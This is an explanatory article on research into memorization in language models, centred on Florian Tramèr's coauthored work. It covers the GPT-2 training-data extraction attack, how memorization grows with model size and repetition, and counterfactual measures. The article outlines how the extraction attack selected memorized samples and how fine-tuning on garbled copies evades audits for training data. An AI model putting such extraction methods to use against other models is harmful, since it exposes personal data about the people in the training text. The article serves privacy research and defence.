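# Florian Tramèr's Work on Memorization in Language Models

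## What memorization means and how Tramèr came to study it

Florian Tramèr is an assistant professor of computer science at ETH Zurich, where he leads the SPY Lab. Since 2020 he has coauthored a series of papers on memorization in language models, the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model memorizes a passage when it stores it from its training text and can reproduce it in its output. Much of that training text comes from the public web, which includes people's addresses and telephone numbers as well as books, news articles and program code. Memorization therefore matters both to the people who appear in the text and to those who wrote it.

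### How a model can store a passage

A language model handles text as a string of tokens, each a word or a part of a word. Its basic operation is to compute, from the tokens so far, a probability for every token that might come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

Pr(x₁, …, xₙ) = Pr(x₁) · Pr(x₂ | x₁) · … · Pr(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that the model assigns a higher probability to the training documents. The usual measure is the loss, the negative logarithm of the product above, which is low when the model gives a high probability to each token that actually comes next. To generate text, a program repeatedly runs the model to get probabilities for the next token, picks a token and appends it to the text. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token,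 while other methods draw at random from the likely ones.

This objective does not distinguish between learning how English works and learning a page by heart. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues observed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) that a model would solve the task optimally if it memorized the right next token for every prefix in its training set.

Many researchers nevertheless assumed that the quantity of text would prevent this. OpenAI trained GPT-2, a family of models whose largest member has 1.5 billion parameters, on 40 gigabytes of web text in about 12 passes. The loss on that text was only about 10% lower than on text the model had never seen. A model that had memorized its training set would show a much wider gap, which is known as overfitting. Carlini and colleagues quote the prevailing view that copying from any given work would be "at most, de minimis",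 a legal term for too slight to matter. But the loss is an average over all 40 gigabytes, so a few thousand passages that the model predicts almost perfectly hardly change it.

To test for memorized passages, researchers split a piece of training text into a prefix and a suffix, prompt the model with the prefix, and check whether it continues with the suffix. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives 50 tokens as the common length for each. The same paper distinguishes memorization, which is the encoding of a passage in the model's parameters, from extraction, which is getting the model to output that passage. A model may therefore have memorized text that no one has yet found a prompt to extract.

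Two defences, deduplication and differential privacy, come up throughout this literature. Deduplication removes repeated text from a dataset before training. OpenAI had deduplicated GPT-2's data, but only at the level of whole documents, so a passage quoted on many different pages could still appear many times. Differential privacy changes the training procedure to limit how much any one record can affect the resulting model. In its standard form, adding or removing a record may change the probability of any set of outcomes by a factor of at most e^ε, where a small ε means strong protection. It lengthens training and often reduces accuracy, particularly on rare material, and OpenAI did not use it for GPT-2 or GPT-3.

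### The GPT-2 extraction study

Earlier extraction attacks had worked on small models under artificial conditions, or had looked for a secret whose form the attacker already knew. In 2020, a team of twelve attacked a large model without looking for any particular text. Nicholas Carlini of Google was the first author, and Tramèr, then at Stanford, was the second. The team chose GPT-2 because the model and the web pages it was trained on were both public, so a successful attack would expose little new information. The attackers could query the model and see its probabilities, but could not inspect its internal workings.

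They began by generating 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each, 200,000 with each of three methods. The first method started from an empty prompt. The second made the first 20 tokens unusually random to vary the openings, then sampled normally. The third prompted the model with five to ten tokens from web pages the team had collected separately.

The harder part was guessing which samples were memorized. The text that GPT-2 predicted most easily included phrases repeated over and over, the numbers from 1 to 100, and boilerplate such as the MIT software licence, which occurs thousands of times online. The team therefore compared GPT-2's predictions with a second measure, such as the predictions of a smaller GPT-2 or how well the text was compressed by zlib, an ordinary file-compression program. Repetitive text compresses well. If zlib compresses a sample badly but GPT-2 still predicts it easily,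 that is probably because the text was in its training data. Applying six such scores to the three sets of samples gave 18 rankings, and the team took 100 candidates from the top 1,000 of each.

One of four authors then checked each of the 1,800 candidates by hand, searching the web for an exact match, and OpenAI compared them with the training data. Together they identified 604 distinct memorized examples, or 33.5% of the candidates. The best combination, web-page prompts ranked by zlib, yielded 67 memorized examples out of 100 candidates. Ranking the empty-prompt samples by GPT-2's confidence yielded 9.

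Neither percentage measures how much of its training data GPT-2 had memorized, or how often it repeats that data. The candidates came from the top of rankings designed to find memorized text, so 33.5% measures how well the attack picks candidates. The count of 604 is a lower bound because the team inspected only 1,800 of 600,000 samples, the web search could miss memorized passages, and OpenAI's comparison could only confirm passages the team had already found. Nor could anyone check passages the model had memorized but did not produce. The comparison with the training data was fuzzy, so it could also accept false matches, but this is a small problem compared with the number of samples nobody inspected.

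News was the largest group, with 109 examples, followed by log files and error reports with 79. Outside the news, 46 examples named private or public individuals. Contact details appeared in 32, and 31 were code. In one case the model produced a person's full name, postal address, email address, telephone number and fax number. The team was especially interested in text that appeared in very few documents, and defined a string as "k-eidetic memorized" if someone can extract it and it appears in at most k training documents. Some of the extracted strings appeared in just one document. Because the definition counts documents rather than repetitions, a string repeated many times on one page still has k = 1.

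Later work by an overlapping group of authors, again including Tramèr, also recovered training text from ChatGPT.

### One sentence, three questions

Extraction shows that memorization happens, but measuring it requires deciding what to count. Suppose, for example, that one page in a training set contains the sentence "For piano lessons in Elmsworth, please call Dora Quill on 555-0173."

A tester can give the model everything up to "on" and check whether greedy decoding produces exactly those digits. The 2022 paper on how memorization grows with scale uses this test, which is easy to run millions of times.

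A correct answer does not prove that the model learned the number from this page, since the number may appear on a dozen others. Other parts of the sentence can be predicted without memorization, because any competent model will guess "call" after "please" in an advertisement. To measure what the page itself contributed, we need to know how well a model would do without training on it, which is the idea behind counterfactual memorization.

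The model might also write "ring Dora Quill, 555 0173". Anyone who reads this can call Dora Quill, but a program that searches for the original string won't find it, and a filter that blocks only exact copies will let it through.

Different people led the work on these questions. The 2022 scaling paper lists its authors alphabetically, so Tramèr's place near the end doesn't show how much he contributed. He also coauthored *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, whose first author is Chiyuan Zhang, and *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, a paper on exact-match filters whose first author is Daphne Ippolito. The public code for the attack in the GPT-2 study is in a repository under Tramèr's user name.

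According to the Foresight Institute's *Florian Tramer*, a first-person profile, Tramèr took his doctorate at Stanford under the cryptographer Dan Boneh and spent a year at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, before joining ETH Zurich. Schmidt Sciences, one of his funders, also lists ETH Zurich as his current post on its page *Florian Tramèr*. It supports his work on guardrails against malicious instructions hidden in the text that an AI system reads, which is a separate project from his memorization research. Both are part of his wider interest in how AI systems behave at their worst.

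### Privacy, copyright and how much memorization matters

Memorization raises different problems for privacy and for copyright. A model can breach someone's privacy by revealing a single telephone number, even if it gets the surrounding sentence wrong. Copyright is more concerned with how much of a protected work the model reproduces and how closely, and it applies even to works that are widely sold. Concern about copyright has grown since 2020. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that some copyrighted books could be reconstructed almost completely from models with public weights.

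The fullest statement on privacy that bears Tramèr's name is a position paper from his time at Google, *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022). Its demanding standard is that a model preserves privacy only if it reveals private information in the right contexts and to the right people. This draws on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, under which the propriety of an information flow depends on the sender, the recipient, the person concerned, the kind of information, and the terms on which it is shared. The person whose contact details GPT-2 output had posted them openly for a software project, but by this standard, reproducing them in unrelated text is still a violation.

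Brown and colleagues ask whether the standard defences can meet this requirement. Sanitization, the removal of private details from the data, works for items with a fixed format, such as a social security number in consecutive digits. It fails when someone spells out the digits, and it is unlikely to work for a secret in ordinary prose. In their main example, Alice tells Bob that she is getting a divorce. Bob asks about custody of the children and later mentions the divorce to Charlie. Deleting Alice's messages would not remove the secret, because Bob's messages also reveal it.

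The same example shows a limit of differential privacy. Its guarantee applies to a record, and even if a record means everything one user has written, other people's records also mention Alice's divorce. For a secret spread over k users' records, the bound weakens from ε to kε. Yet a secret does not become less private because many people share it. More than 300 journalists, for example, discussed the Panama Papers, the leaked files on offshore companies, for a year before publication. Deduplication does not help either, because messages on the same subject may not resemble one another. Brown and colleagues do not dispute the mathematics of differential privacy, and they accept that a model with this protection is better than the same model without it. They object only to presenting the guarantee as if it covered everything people mean by privacy.

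They conclude that developers should train models only on text that its authors meant for the public, and perhaps adapt a model further on a user's own device with that user's data. They argue that consent forms would not remove the need for this, since one person cannot consent on behalf of everyone else in a conversation. But deciding whether the author of a web page meant it for everyone, indefinitely, requires a judgment about context, and they have just argued that existing algorithms cannot make such judgments. They acknowledge that separating out this text "remains challenging", and they offer no procedure for it.

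In *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) argue that memorization receives too much attention. They classified 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. Of these, 48.4% dealt with leakage of training data and 43.6% with exposure of users' conversations, the latter mostly through work on private or decentralized computation. The remaining papers, under 8%, covered leaks through AI agents that act on a user's behalf, inferring personal traits from harmless-looking text, and gathering scattered facts about one person.

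Mireshghallah and Li call verbatim repetition of pre-training data, the huge general corpus a model learns from first, "overrated" as a threat. Developers now train on vast and varied corpora with few passes, and exact extraction usually requires a lot of repetition. Mireshghallah and Li make an exception for fine-tuning, later training on a smaller dataset, because it involves more passes and the data often come from users.

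They cite the GPT-2 study to support the claim that text seen fewer than four times poses no significant risk. This is an odd choice, since Carlini and colleagues presented their results as proof that extraction was practical, and recovered strings from single documents. The two positions are closer than they seem, though, because GPT-2's training made about 12 passes over the data, repeating even unique pages. The study therefore does not settle what happens to a page that appears only once in training. Their dismissal of copyright risk in the same sentence is harder to defend, at least for well-known books, given the later reconstructions.

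Mireshghallah and Li largely agree with Brown and colleagues about what privacy is. Both groups use contextual integrity, and both deny that putting text on the web amounts to consent to its use in training. Brown and colleagues even say that people protect secrets by judging when to share them, not by forgetting them, which implies that memorization is only part of the problem. The two groups differ over how much weight to give the evidence from attacks. Brown and colleagues expect attacks to improve and so treat today's results as underestimates, whereas Mireshghallah and Li think the larger dangers now lie outside the training set. For instance, careful selection of training text would not have protected users of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek whose chat histories were found in an openly accessible database in January 2025.

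## How memorization grows with model size, repetition and prompt length

The GPT-2 study showed that a large model memorizes some of its training text, but could not estimate how much. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They had the models' training data, so they could check whether outputs were copied from it.

### The definition and its limits

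They call a string s extractable from a model with k tokens of context if s follows a k-token prefix p somewhere in the training data and the model, using greedy decoding, produces exactly s when prompted with p. Dora Quill's telephone number would count if the model completed the advertisement with exactly the right digits.

They preferred this definition mainly because applying it takes little computation. Measuring counterfactual memorization, or testing how far a model falls short of differential privacy, means training hundreds or thousands of models. An earlier measure called exposure requires thousands of generations per sequence and works only for secrets that researchers have planted in the data. The k-eidetic definition from the GPT-2 study suits text that a model produces unprompted, but it is less useful for estimating how much a model has memorized in total.

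Greedy decoding has a drawback, though. It gives one output per prompt, so a passage that the model would produce in one attempt out of three can still count as not memorized. A later definition by Hayes and colleagues, which *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* sets out, allows for repeated attempts. A passage is (n, p)-extractable if n independent samples contain the exact suffix at least once with probability p or more. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, the number of attempts needed is

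n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

A passage with a 1% chance of being extracted per attempt takes 69 attempts to reach an even chance. Besides greedy decoding, Carlini and colleagues tried a beam search that tracks 100 candidate continuations at once, which raised the share of text extracted by just under 2 percentage points on average. They left out random sampling, which most deployed models use, because it favours novel text and they wanted to find as much memorized text as possible.

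### Two samples of the Pile

The main experiments used the GPT-Neo family, four public models with 125 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion and 6 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes of books, web pages, code and other text. Testing every sequence in the Pile with the largest model would have taken more than 30 years on one graphics processor, so the team tested samples.

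A uniform sample, in which every sequence is equally likely to be chosen, can estimate the memorization rate for the whole dataset. But heavily repeated text is so rare that a uniform sample of 50,000 sequences would contain too little of it to show how repetition affects memorization. The team therefore also built a balanced sample of about 500,000 sequences of up to 500 tokens, with 1,000 sequences for each combination of length and number of repetitions. One group, for example, held sequences that occur 6 to 8 times in the Pile, and another held those that occur 724 to 861 times. To find them, the team used a suffix array, an index that sorts every position in the dataset by the text that follows it, so that identical passages end up side by side. In each test, the model received all but the last 50 tokens (about 25 words) of a sequence and had to reproduce those 50 tokens exactly.

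The balanced sample can show how extraction rises with repetition, but its average extraction rate does not apply to the Pile as a whole, because the sample contains a far larger share of repeated text.

### The three trends

On the balanced sample, a model with ten times the parameters reproduced 19 percentage points more of the sequences, so doubling the parameters adds about 5.7 points. A straight line fits the results almost perfectly when the parameter count is plotted on a logarithmic scale (R² = 99.8%), but the fit uses only four models, and the trend must flatten before it reaches 100%.

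Larger models' ability to predict text they have never seen explains only a small part of the GPT-Neo results. The team tested this by giving the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which had trained on a different dataset. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the sequences, against 40% for the GPT-Neo model of similar size, and larger GPT-2 models did no better than smaller ones. GPT-2's correct completions were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases.

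The larger models did not reproduce everything that the smaller ones did. In one count, the smallest model reproduced 4,812 sequences and the largest 14,792, but the largest failed to reproduce 293 of the smallest model's sequences. Only the smallest model reproduced a conference notice in which "United Kingdom" was missing its last letter. It copied the error, while the two largest models corrected it, and an exact-match test counts the correction as a failure.

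Extraction also increased log-linearly with the number of times a sequence occurred in the training data, over a range of 2 to 900 occurrences. Models rarely reproduced text that occurred only a few times. The 6-billion-parameter model reproduced some sequences that occurred twice, but these tended to be easy to complete.

Prompt length had a similar effect. The largest model reproduced 33% of the sequences with 50 tokens of context and 65% with 450, or roughly 10 points more for each doubling. The length of the sequence itself made almost no difference when the prompts were equally long. Carlini and colleagues call the effect of prompt length the "discoverability phenomenon", because some memorization shows up only when the prompt is long enough. This makes attacks harder, since an attacker seldom has hundreds of tokens of the exact text that precedes a secret. It also makes audits harder,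 since an auditor without the training data will miss much of what a model has memorized. However, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) points out that a longer prompt reveals more only where there is more memorized text to reveal.

The uniform sample gave much lower rates. With 950 tokens of context, the largest GPT-Neo model reproduced the next 50 tokens 7% of the time and the smallest 4%, while the largest GPT-2 managed 2%. Model size had less effect than the balanced sample might suggest, since 48 times as many parameters did not double the rate. GPT-2 was also nearly twice as accurate with 950 tokens of context as with 50, so some of the benefit of a long prompt comes from ordinary prediction. Carlini and colleagues conclude that the largest GPT-Neo model could reproduce at least 1% of the Pile that GPT-2 could not. The GPT-2 study's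 corresponding lower bound was 0.00000015% of the training data, and most of that difference comes from using training text as prompts.

Even the 1% figure misses some copying, because a passage may have several continuations in the Pile and the test accepted only the one from the sampled sequence. Accepting any continuation found in the dataset roughly doubled the rate for text repeated 100 times, but this took too much computation to use throughout.

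### Replications on other models

The team expected the same trends in other model families. Size had the same effect everywhere, but repetition did not.

Google's T5 models learn by filling in gaps in a text instead of predicting the next token. The team counted a sequence as memorized by T5 if the model correctly restored a random 15% of its tokens. The 3-billion-parameter T5 did this for 3.5% of sequences repeated 100 times. The 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo reproduced 53.6% of such sequences when given 150 tokens of context. The training method may explain part of the gap, but the tests and training data also differ. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* reports that diffusion language models, a newer kind that also learns by filling in masked tokens, leak much less memorized personal information than next-token models do.

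T5's memorization rate did not rise steadily with repetition. Sequences that occurred 138 to 158 times were memorized more often than those that occurred 159 to 196 times, and the difference was statistically significant. The sequences in the less frequent group were mostly whitespace, which is easy to predict.

A second replication tested deduplication, using three 1.5-billion-parameter models from earlier work. One was trained on C4, a large set of English web pages, the second on C4 without near-duplicate documents, and the third on C4 without repeated strings of 50 tokens. For sequences that occurred fewer than 35 times in the original C4, removing repeated strings cut the extraction rate from 3.6% to 1.2%. The benefit disappeared for sequences that occurred more than about 100 times, and sequences that occurred at least 408 times had the highest extraction rate. Carlini and colleagues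 suspect that the deduplication missed some copies, because any method that runs over hundreds of gigabytes takes shortcuts and because people can reasonably disagree about what counts as a duplicate.

The OPT models, which range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, were trained on a deduplicated dataset that partly overlaps with the Pile. Their memorization followed nearly the same trends as GPT-Neo's, but the rates were orders of magnitude lower. Even the 66-billion-parameter OPT, the largest the team could test, reproduced less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo.

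Carlini and colleagues offer two explanations for why OPT appeared to memorize less. Careful data selection and training may reduce memorization, or a slight change in the mix of data may greatly change which text a model memorizes. If the second explanation is right, OPT might have memorized just as much, but from text the team did not test. They could not tell which was right without OPT's training data. Either way, parameter count alone cannot predict how much of a given text a model will reproduce.

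### Near-duplicates and the repetition count

The repetition trend is based on counts of exact copies. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) argue in *Mosaic Memory* that such counts are misleading because models also learn a passage from near-duplicates. They found that almost 30% of the repeated sequences in the Pile had at least one near-duplicate with no more than four tokens changed, and 10% had as many near-duplicates as exact copies. Carlini (2025) concedes in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, an essay for lawyers, that a sequence counted as occurring once in the 2022 results may have had a million almost identical copies.

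Near-duplicates of a passage also contribute to its memorization, though less than exact copies do. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, wrote artificial passages of 100 tokens and flipped a coin to decide which to add, along with altered copies, to the training data of four small models. They then used membership inference, which tests from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data, and calculated how many exact copies would have given the same result. A copy with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced counted for 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, and one with half its tokens replaced counted for 0.13 to 0.19.

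Such copies are common even in datasets from which developers have removed duplicate documents. In one such dataset, SlimPajama, a sequence with 1,000 exact copies had on average another 3,000 copies that differed in about 10% of their tokens. At the rates that Shilov and colleagues measured, those would add the equivalent of at least 1,800 exact copies. Such near-copies may also explain why deduplicating C4 did so little to reduce memorization of the most repeated text.

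None of this undermines the size trend, since every model was tested on the same passages. But it does mean that the repetition curve doesn't show how many copies of a text a model needs to see to memorize it. Near-duplicates may also matter more as models improve. Shilov and colleagues found that shared tokens mattered far more than shared meaning, but they studied small models. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) reports that texts with the same meaning, such as translations, act increasingly like exact duplicates as models become more capable.

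*Beyond Frequency* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) appears to challenge the trend more directly, but its result cannot show whether repetition helps sequences become memorized. In a family of models trained on the Pile, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found that the scores of memorized sequences rose only from 0.95 to 0.99 as repetitions went from 0 to 60. They had first sorted the sequences by whether the model reproduced them, so those in the memorized group had little room to score higher.

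### A controlled test of repetition

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided the counting problem by choosing the number of copies themselves. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. They inserted book passages, biographies, chat logs and test questions into the training data of half the models, randomly assigning each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They first removed training documents that matched the longer inserted texts. Random assignment should spread any remaining near-duplicates evenly across the groups, so differences between groups come from the inserted copies.

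The experiment confirms that repetition causes memorization, and that the larger model memorizes a text from fewer copies. It also shows that memorization depends on a text's share of the training data, as well as on the number of copies. With the same inserted texts, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized less on nearly every task when it trained on 500 billion tokens than when it trained on 100 billion.

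Memorization also depends on when a model sees a text during training. When Wei and colleagues inserted the texts only during the first quarter of training, the finished 1-billion-parameter model had not memorized them. Inserting them only in the last quarter led to more memorization than spreading them throughout. Wei and colleagues recommend that developers train on larger datasets and put sensitive text early in training. Developers would need to know which text is sensitive to place it early, and Brown and colleagues gave no procedure for deciding that.

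*Hubble* also gives evidence on whether models memorize text that appears only once, a question the GPT-2 study could not settle. For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, Wei and colleagues scored several membership inference methods on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The methods scored between 0.52 and 0.58 on texts inserted once, and close to 1.0 on texts inserted 64 times. Yet on three sets of test questions, models trained on 100 billion tokens became more accurate after seeing a question and its answer just once.

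An exact-match test misses weaker signs that a model has learned from a text. When Wikipedia passages appeared four times, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens predicted them measurably better than passages it had not seen. A difference in exact reproduction appeared only at 16 copies. Models rarely reproduce text with few repetitions, as the 2022 work found, but they may still have learned something from it.

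### Memorization rates in developers' reports

Some developers now run a version of the 2022 test on their own models. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes prompting models with 50 tokens of training text and comparing the next 50 with the original. It counts exact matches and approximate ones that differ by up to 10%. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the report on a larger Google model family, describes using the same procedure on more than 700,000 documents.

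Both reports show lower memorization rates than for earlier models, but they plot the rates on logarithmic charts, and the Gemma 3 text gives no percentages. The Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters differed only marginally, while the 1-billion-parameter model memorized less. This size effect is weaker than in the balanced sample of 2022, but the uniform sample is the fairer comparison, and its size effect was also modest. Approximate matches were about 24 times as common as exact ones in Gemma 3, so reporting only the exact rate would leave out most of the detectable copying.

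A low rate on this test suggests that the model reproduces little typical training text, but it is weak evidence about the worst case. The samples are spread across the training data, with no extra weight for repeated passages, and the 50-token prompts are short. In 2022, a 450-token prompt extracted about twice as much as a 50-token prompt from the same model. Neither Google report found personal information in the memorized outputs, which is reassuring, but the same limits apply.

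*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter Google model trained from the start with differential privacy, with ε of at most 2. In a test on about a million samples, VaultGemma showed no memorization, while every ordinary Gemma model showed some, with lower rates in newer versions. The formal guarantee covers a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, and repeated sequences count separately, so it is weaker for text that occurs many times. The protection also reduces performance considerably. VaultGemma does about as well on standard benchmarks as a GPT-2 model of similar size, which was roughly five years old at the time.

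### The trends as predictions and as evidence

Carlini and colleagues warned in 2022 that memorization would probably get worse as models grew, "at least without active mitigations". The falling rates at Google are compatible with that warning, because Google changed its training methods as well as the size of its models. In his 2025 essay, Carlini writes that larger models memorize more when developers train them in the same way. He adds that future models won't necessarily memorize more, since developers may find ways to make smaller models equally useful.

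He is equally cautious about using the results in copyright cases. His papers test for private details such as telephone numbers, whereas copyright protects expressive work. They also use prompts designed to bring out the worst case and report lower bounds, so they do not measure how often a product copies novels in ordinary use.

People suing GitHub over Copilot, its coding assistant, cited the 2022 study to argue that verbatim copying of their code was becoming more likely. In the ruling, which Carlini quotes, the court said it was "unpersuaded" and noted that the study did not focus exclusively on Copilot or its underlying model and did not examine the plaintiffs' code. The plaintiffs had tried and failed to make Copilot produce an identical copy, and they had conceded that its suggestions were more often modified versions. Carlini agrees with the court's reading and adds that his team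 tested base models, which had not yet had the further training that turns them into products.

However, the court treated a claim by the defendant, GitHub, as an independent finding. It said the study "concluded" that Copilot "rarely emits memorized code in benign situations", but Carlini and colleagues had not tested this. They wrote that Copilot "reportedly" behaves this way and cited an article on GitHub's own website.

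## Telling memorized text from predictable text

The 2022 extraction test also counts text a model could have guessed. The comparison with GPT-2 gives a rough correction for a whole sample, but it does not show which passages a model memorized. To find that out, researchers need to compare models trained on a passage with models that were not.

### Counterfactual memorization

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, made this comparison directly. They trained many models on random parts of a dataset, so that some models had seen any given document and others had not. The counterfactual memorization of a document x is the difference between the two groups:

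mem(x) = (mean accuracy on x of models trained with x) − (mean accuracy on x of models trained without x)

Accuracy here is the share of tokens for which a model's top guess is correct, given the true preceding tokens. Vitaly Feldman had proposed the formula in 2020 for classifiers, which sort items into categories.

Suppose Dora Quill's advertisement has 20 tokens. If models trained on it predict 18 correctly on average and models not trained on it predict 9, its score is 0.90 − 0.45 = 0.45. For a weather page built from a standard template and also 20 tokens long, the figures might be 19 and 18. The page would score only 0.05, although both groups of models predict it better than the advertisement.

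Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models for each of three datasets: RealNews, C4 and the English part of Wiki40B, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each model had about 112 million parameters and trained on a random quarter of the dataset's first 2.1 million documents. About 100 models therefore trained on any given document and about 300 did not, so the same 400 models could be used to score every document. Scores from separate groups of only 96 models put the documents in nearly the same order. Comparing just two models that differ in one document would be less reliable, because training is partly random and the chance differences between two runs would hide the effect of a single document. It would also require a separate pair of models for each document.

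Each model made 60 passes over its training data and began to overfit after about five. By the end, the RealNews models predicted 47.6% of tokens correctly in their training documents and 31.1% in new ones. Because of this gap, even an ordinary document scores well above zero, so a score is useful mainly in comparison with other documents' scores.

Text in unusual formats scored highest, including tables, lists, passages in several languages and articles in capital letters. A recipe for pork and noodle soup scored 0.58. News reports of specific events scored lower, such as a story about a suspended Texas student (0.28). Pages that follow a template scored lowest. Two near-duplicate reports on new stock options, which differed mainly in the company, dates and prices, both scored about 0.04.

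The hardest texts also scored low. Many were badly formatted or in foreign languages, and models trained on them predicted them almost as poorly as models that were not. A low score can therefore mean either that a text is easy to predict without having seen it or that the models failed to learn it.

### Why repetition lowers the score

About 38,000 of the RealNews documents had at least one near-duplicate. Among these, the correlation between a document's score and its number of near-duplicates was −0.39, so documents with more copies tended to score lower. Extraction studies had found the opposite.

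Duplicates lower a document's score because the comparison models may have trained on them. If a document has ten other copies in the dataset, a model trained without that document still has about a 94% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰) of having trained on at least one of the copies. If one copy is enough to learn the text and further copies add nothing, only about 6% of the comparison models would not have learned it, and the advertisement's score would fall from 0.45 to about 0.03.

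The two findings are compatible because they concern different quantities. An extraction test measures whether a finished model can produce a text, and every extra copy makes that more likely. Counterfactual memorization measures the difference one copy makes while the others stay in place. If researchers removed all eleven copies at once, the difference would be large again.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, repeated a late stage of training, 50 billion tokens long, for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and inserted extra documents. They compared the result with the institute's own run, which included no copies of the inserted research papers and used the same data in the same order except where the insertions replaced some of it. One insertion made a paper's tokens about 2% more probable on average, while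 32 insertions roughly doubled their probability. The increase in log-probability was almost exactly proportional to the number of copies.

A low counterfactual score therefore doesn't guarantee privacy. If Dora Quill's number appears on eleven pages, each page may score close to zero even if the model readily repeats the number.

### Tracing a prediction to a document

The same 400 models can also show how training on one document changes predictions about another. Zhang and colleagues define the counterfactual influence of a training document x on a text x′ as

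infl(x ⇒ x′) = (mean accuracy on x′ of models trained with x) − (mean accuracy on x′ of models trained without x)

Counterfactual memorization is the special case of influence in which x′ is x itself. In one pair from RealNews, the training document, a report about a book in which the former Pope Benedict XVI assessed his own papacy, had a memorization score of 0.165. An almost identical report from another website was in the validation set, which none of the models trained on. The influence of the first report on the second was 0.121, meaning that models trained on the first were about 12 percentage points more accurate on the second than models that weren't.

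Most of the strongest pairs were near-copies, and weaker ones were often separate reports of the same event. Documents with memorization scores above 0.4 tended to have less influence, perhaps because many were low-quality text with little in common with anything else. Zhang and colleagues suspect that more capable models would also show strong influence between texts that share a meaning but few words, but their models were too small to test this.

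### The cost of the method and a cheaper substitute

The study used 1,200 models, all tiny by current standards, and no developer could repeat it with large ones. The 60 passes are also far more than developers now make. Banaei and colleagues inserted each document only once, which is closer to current practice, and found much weaker effects. Documents inserted early in the stage had lost at least 79% of their peak effect by the end.

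In *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) propose a measure that needs only one model and no retraining. They divide the probability of a suffix after its own prefix by its average probability after thousands of random prefixes from the training data. The ratio is low for "United States of America", which is fairly likely after many prefixes, and high for a telephone number that is likely after only one.

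On 50 Wikipedia passages, the logarithm of this ratio correlated with counterfactual memorization at 0.71. Tiwari and colleagues then applied the measure to the largest OPT and Llama models they tested. Between 55% and 90% of the sequences that an extraction test would count as memorized failed the new criterion. The 90% figure is for four-token names of people, places and organizations, which are often easy to guess.

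The ratio shows whether a suffix depends on its prefix, but this can be true of text the model hasn't memorized. For example, "5 6 7 8" is very likely after "1 2 3 4" and unlikely after most other text, yet any competent model can predict it by counting. To allow for such cases, Tiwari and colleagues set the cut-off using sequences they knew were easy to predict. This does not guarantee any particular rate of false positives.

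### Completing text that was not in the training data

Researchers can't retrain most finished models without a given passage, so they often rely on a completion test. If a model produces a long exact continuation of a text, they infer that it trained on that text. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested this inference in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025). For models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, they collected the 50-token training sequences whose second half each model could produce when given the first. They then deleted every exact occurrence of those sequences from the training data and trained new models from scratch.

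The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences. When Liu and colleagues also deleted any passage that shared five consecutive tokens with a target, the figure fell to about 1%. The remaining completions were mostly predictable patterns, such as price lists and counting in Roman numerals. The team searched the training data for a random selection of the sequences the models still completed, and found near-duplicates of every one. One such sequence was the sentence from the American Declaration of Independence that begins "We hold these truths to be self-evident", with "(and women)" added after "all men".

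They also showed that someone could exploit the gap deliberately. They took recent texts and fine-tuned models on hundreds of garbled versions of each. In one test, they replaced about half of the tokens with random ones, yet even a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to complete the clean text word for word. A search of the training data for exact overlaps would have missed the source.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) raise a more general objection to extraction tests. They conclude that producing a text does not by itself prove that a model memorized it. For example, a model that correctly answers an addition problem may have calculated the answer, even if the problem was in its training data.

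### Matched comparisons

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, accept that point but think extraction is good evidence of memorization once researchers measure how predictable the text was. They illustrate the problem with a prompt that tells a model to repeat a passage. OLMo 2 32B Instruct repeated 70.1% of passages from its training data and 70.6% of passages it had never seen. The similar rates show that the model was following the instruction, though the first figure alone could look like massive memorization.

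Their remedy is a matched comparison, which works as follows:

1. Collect the passages to test, along with N control passages that the model cannot have trained on. The controls should match the test passages in source, format and length.
2. Choose an acceptable false-positive rate α, the chance of wrongly calling an unseen passage memorized.
3. Run the same extraction procedure on every control and score it, for example by the probability that the model generates the exact suffix.
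4. Rank the control scores from highest to lowest and take the Kth as the threshold, where K is α(N + 1) rounded down.
5. Call a test passage memorized only if its score is above the threshold.

With 5,000 controls and α = 1%, the threshold is the 50th-highest control score. If a test passage were unseen and the controls matched it well, its score would be equally likely to fall at any of the 5,001 places in the combined ranking, so its chance of landing in the top 50 would be just under 1%. A passage that scores below the threshold may still be memorized.

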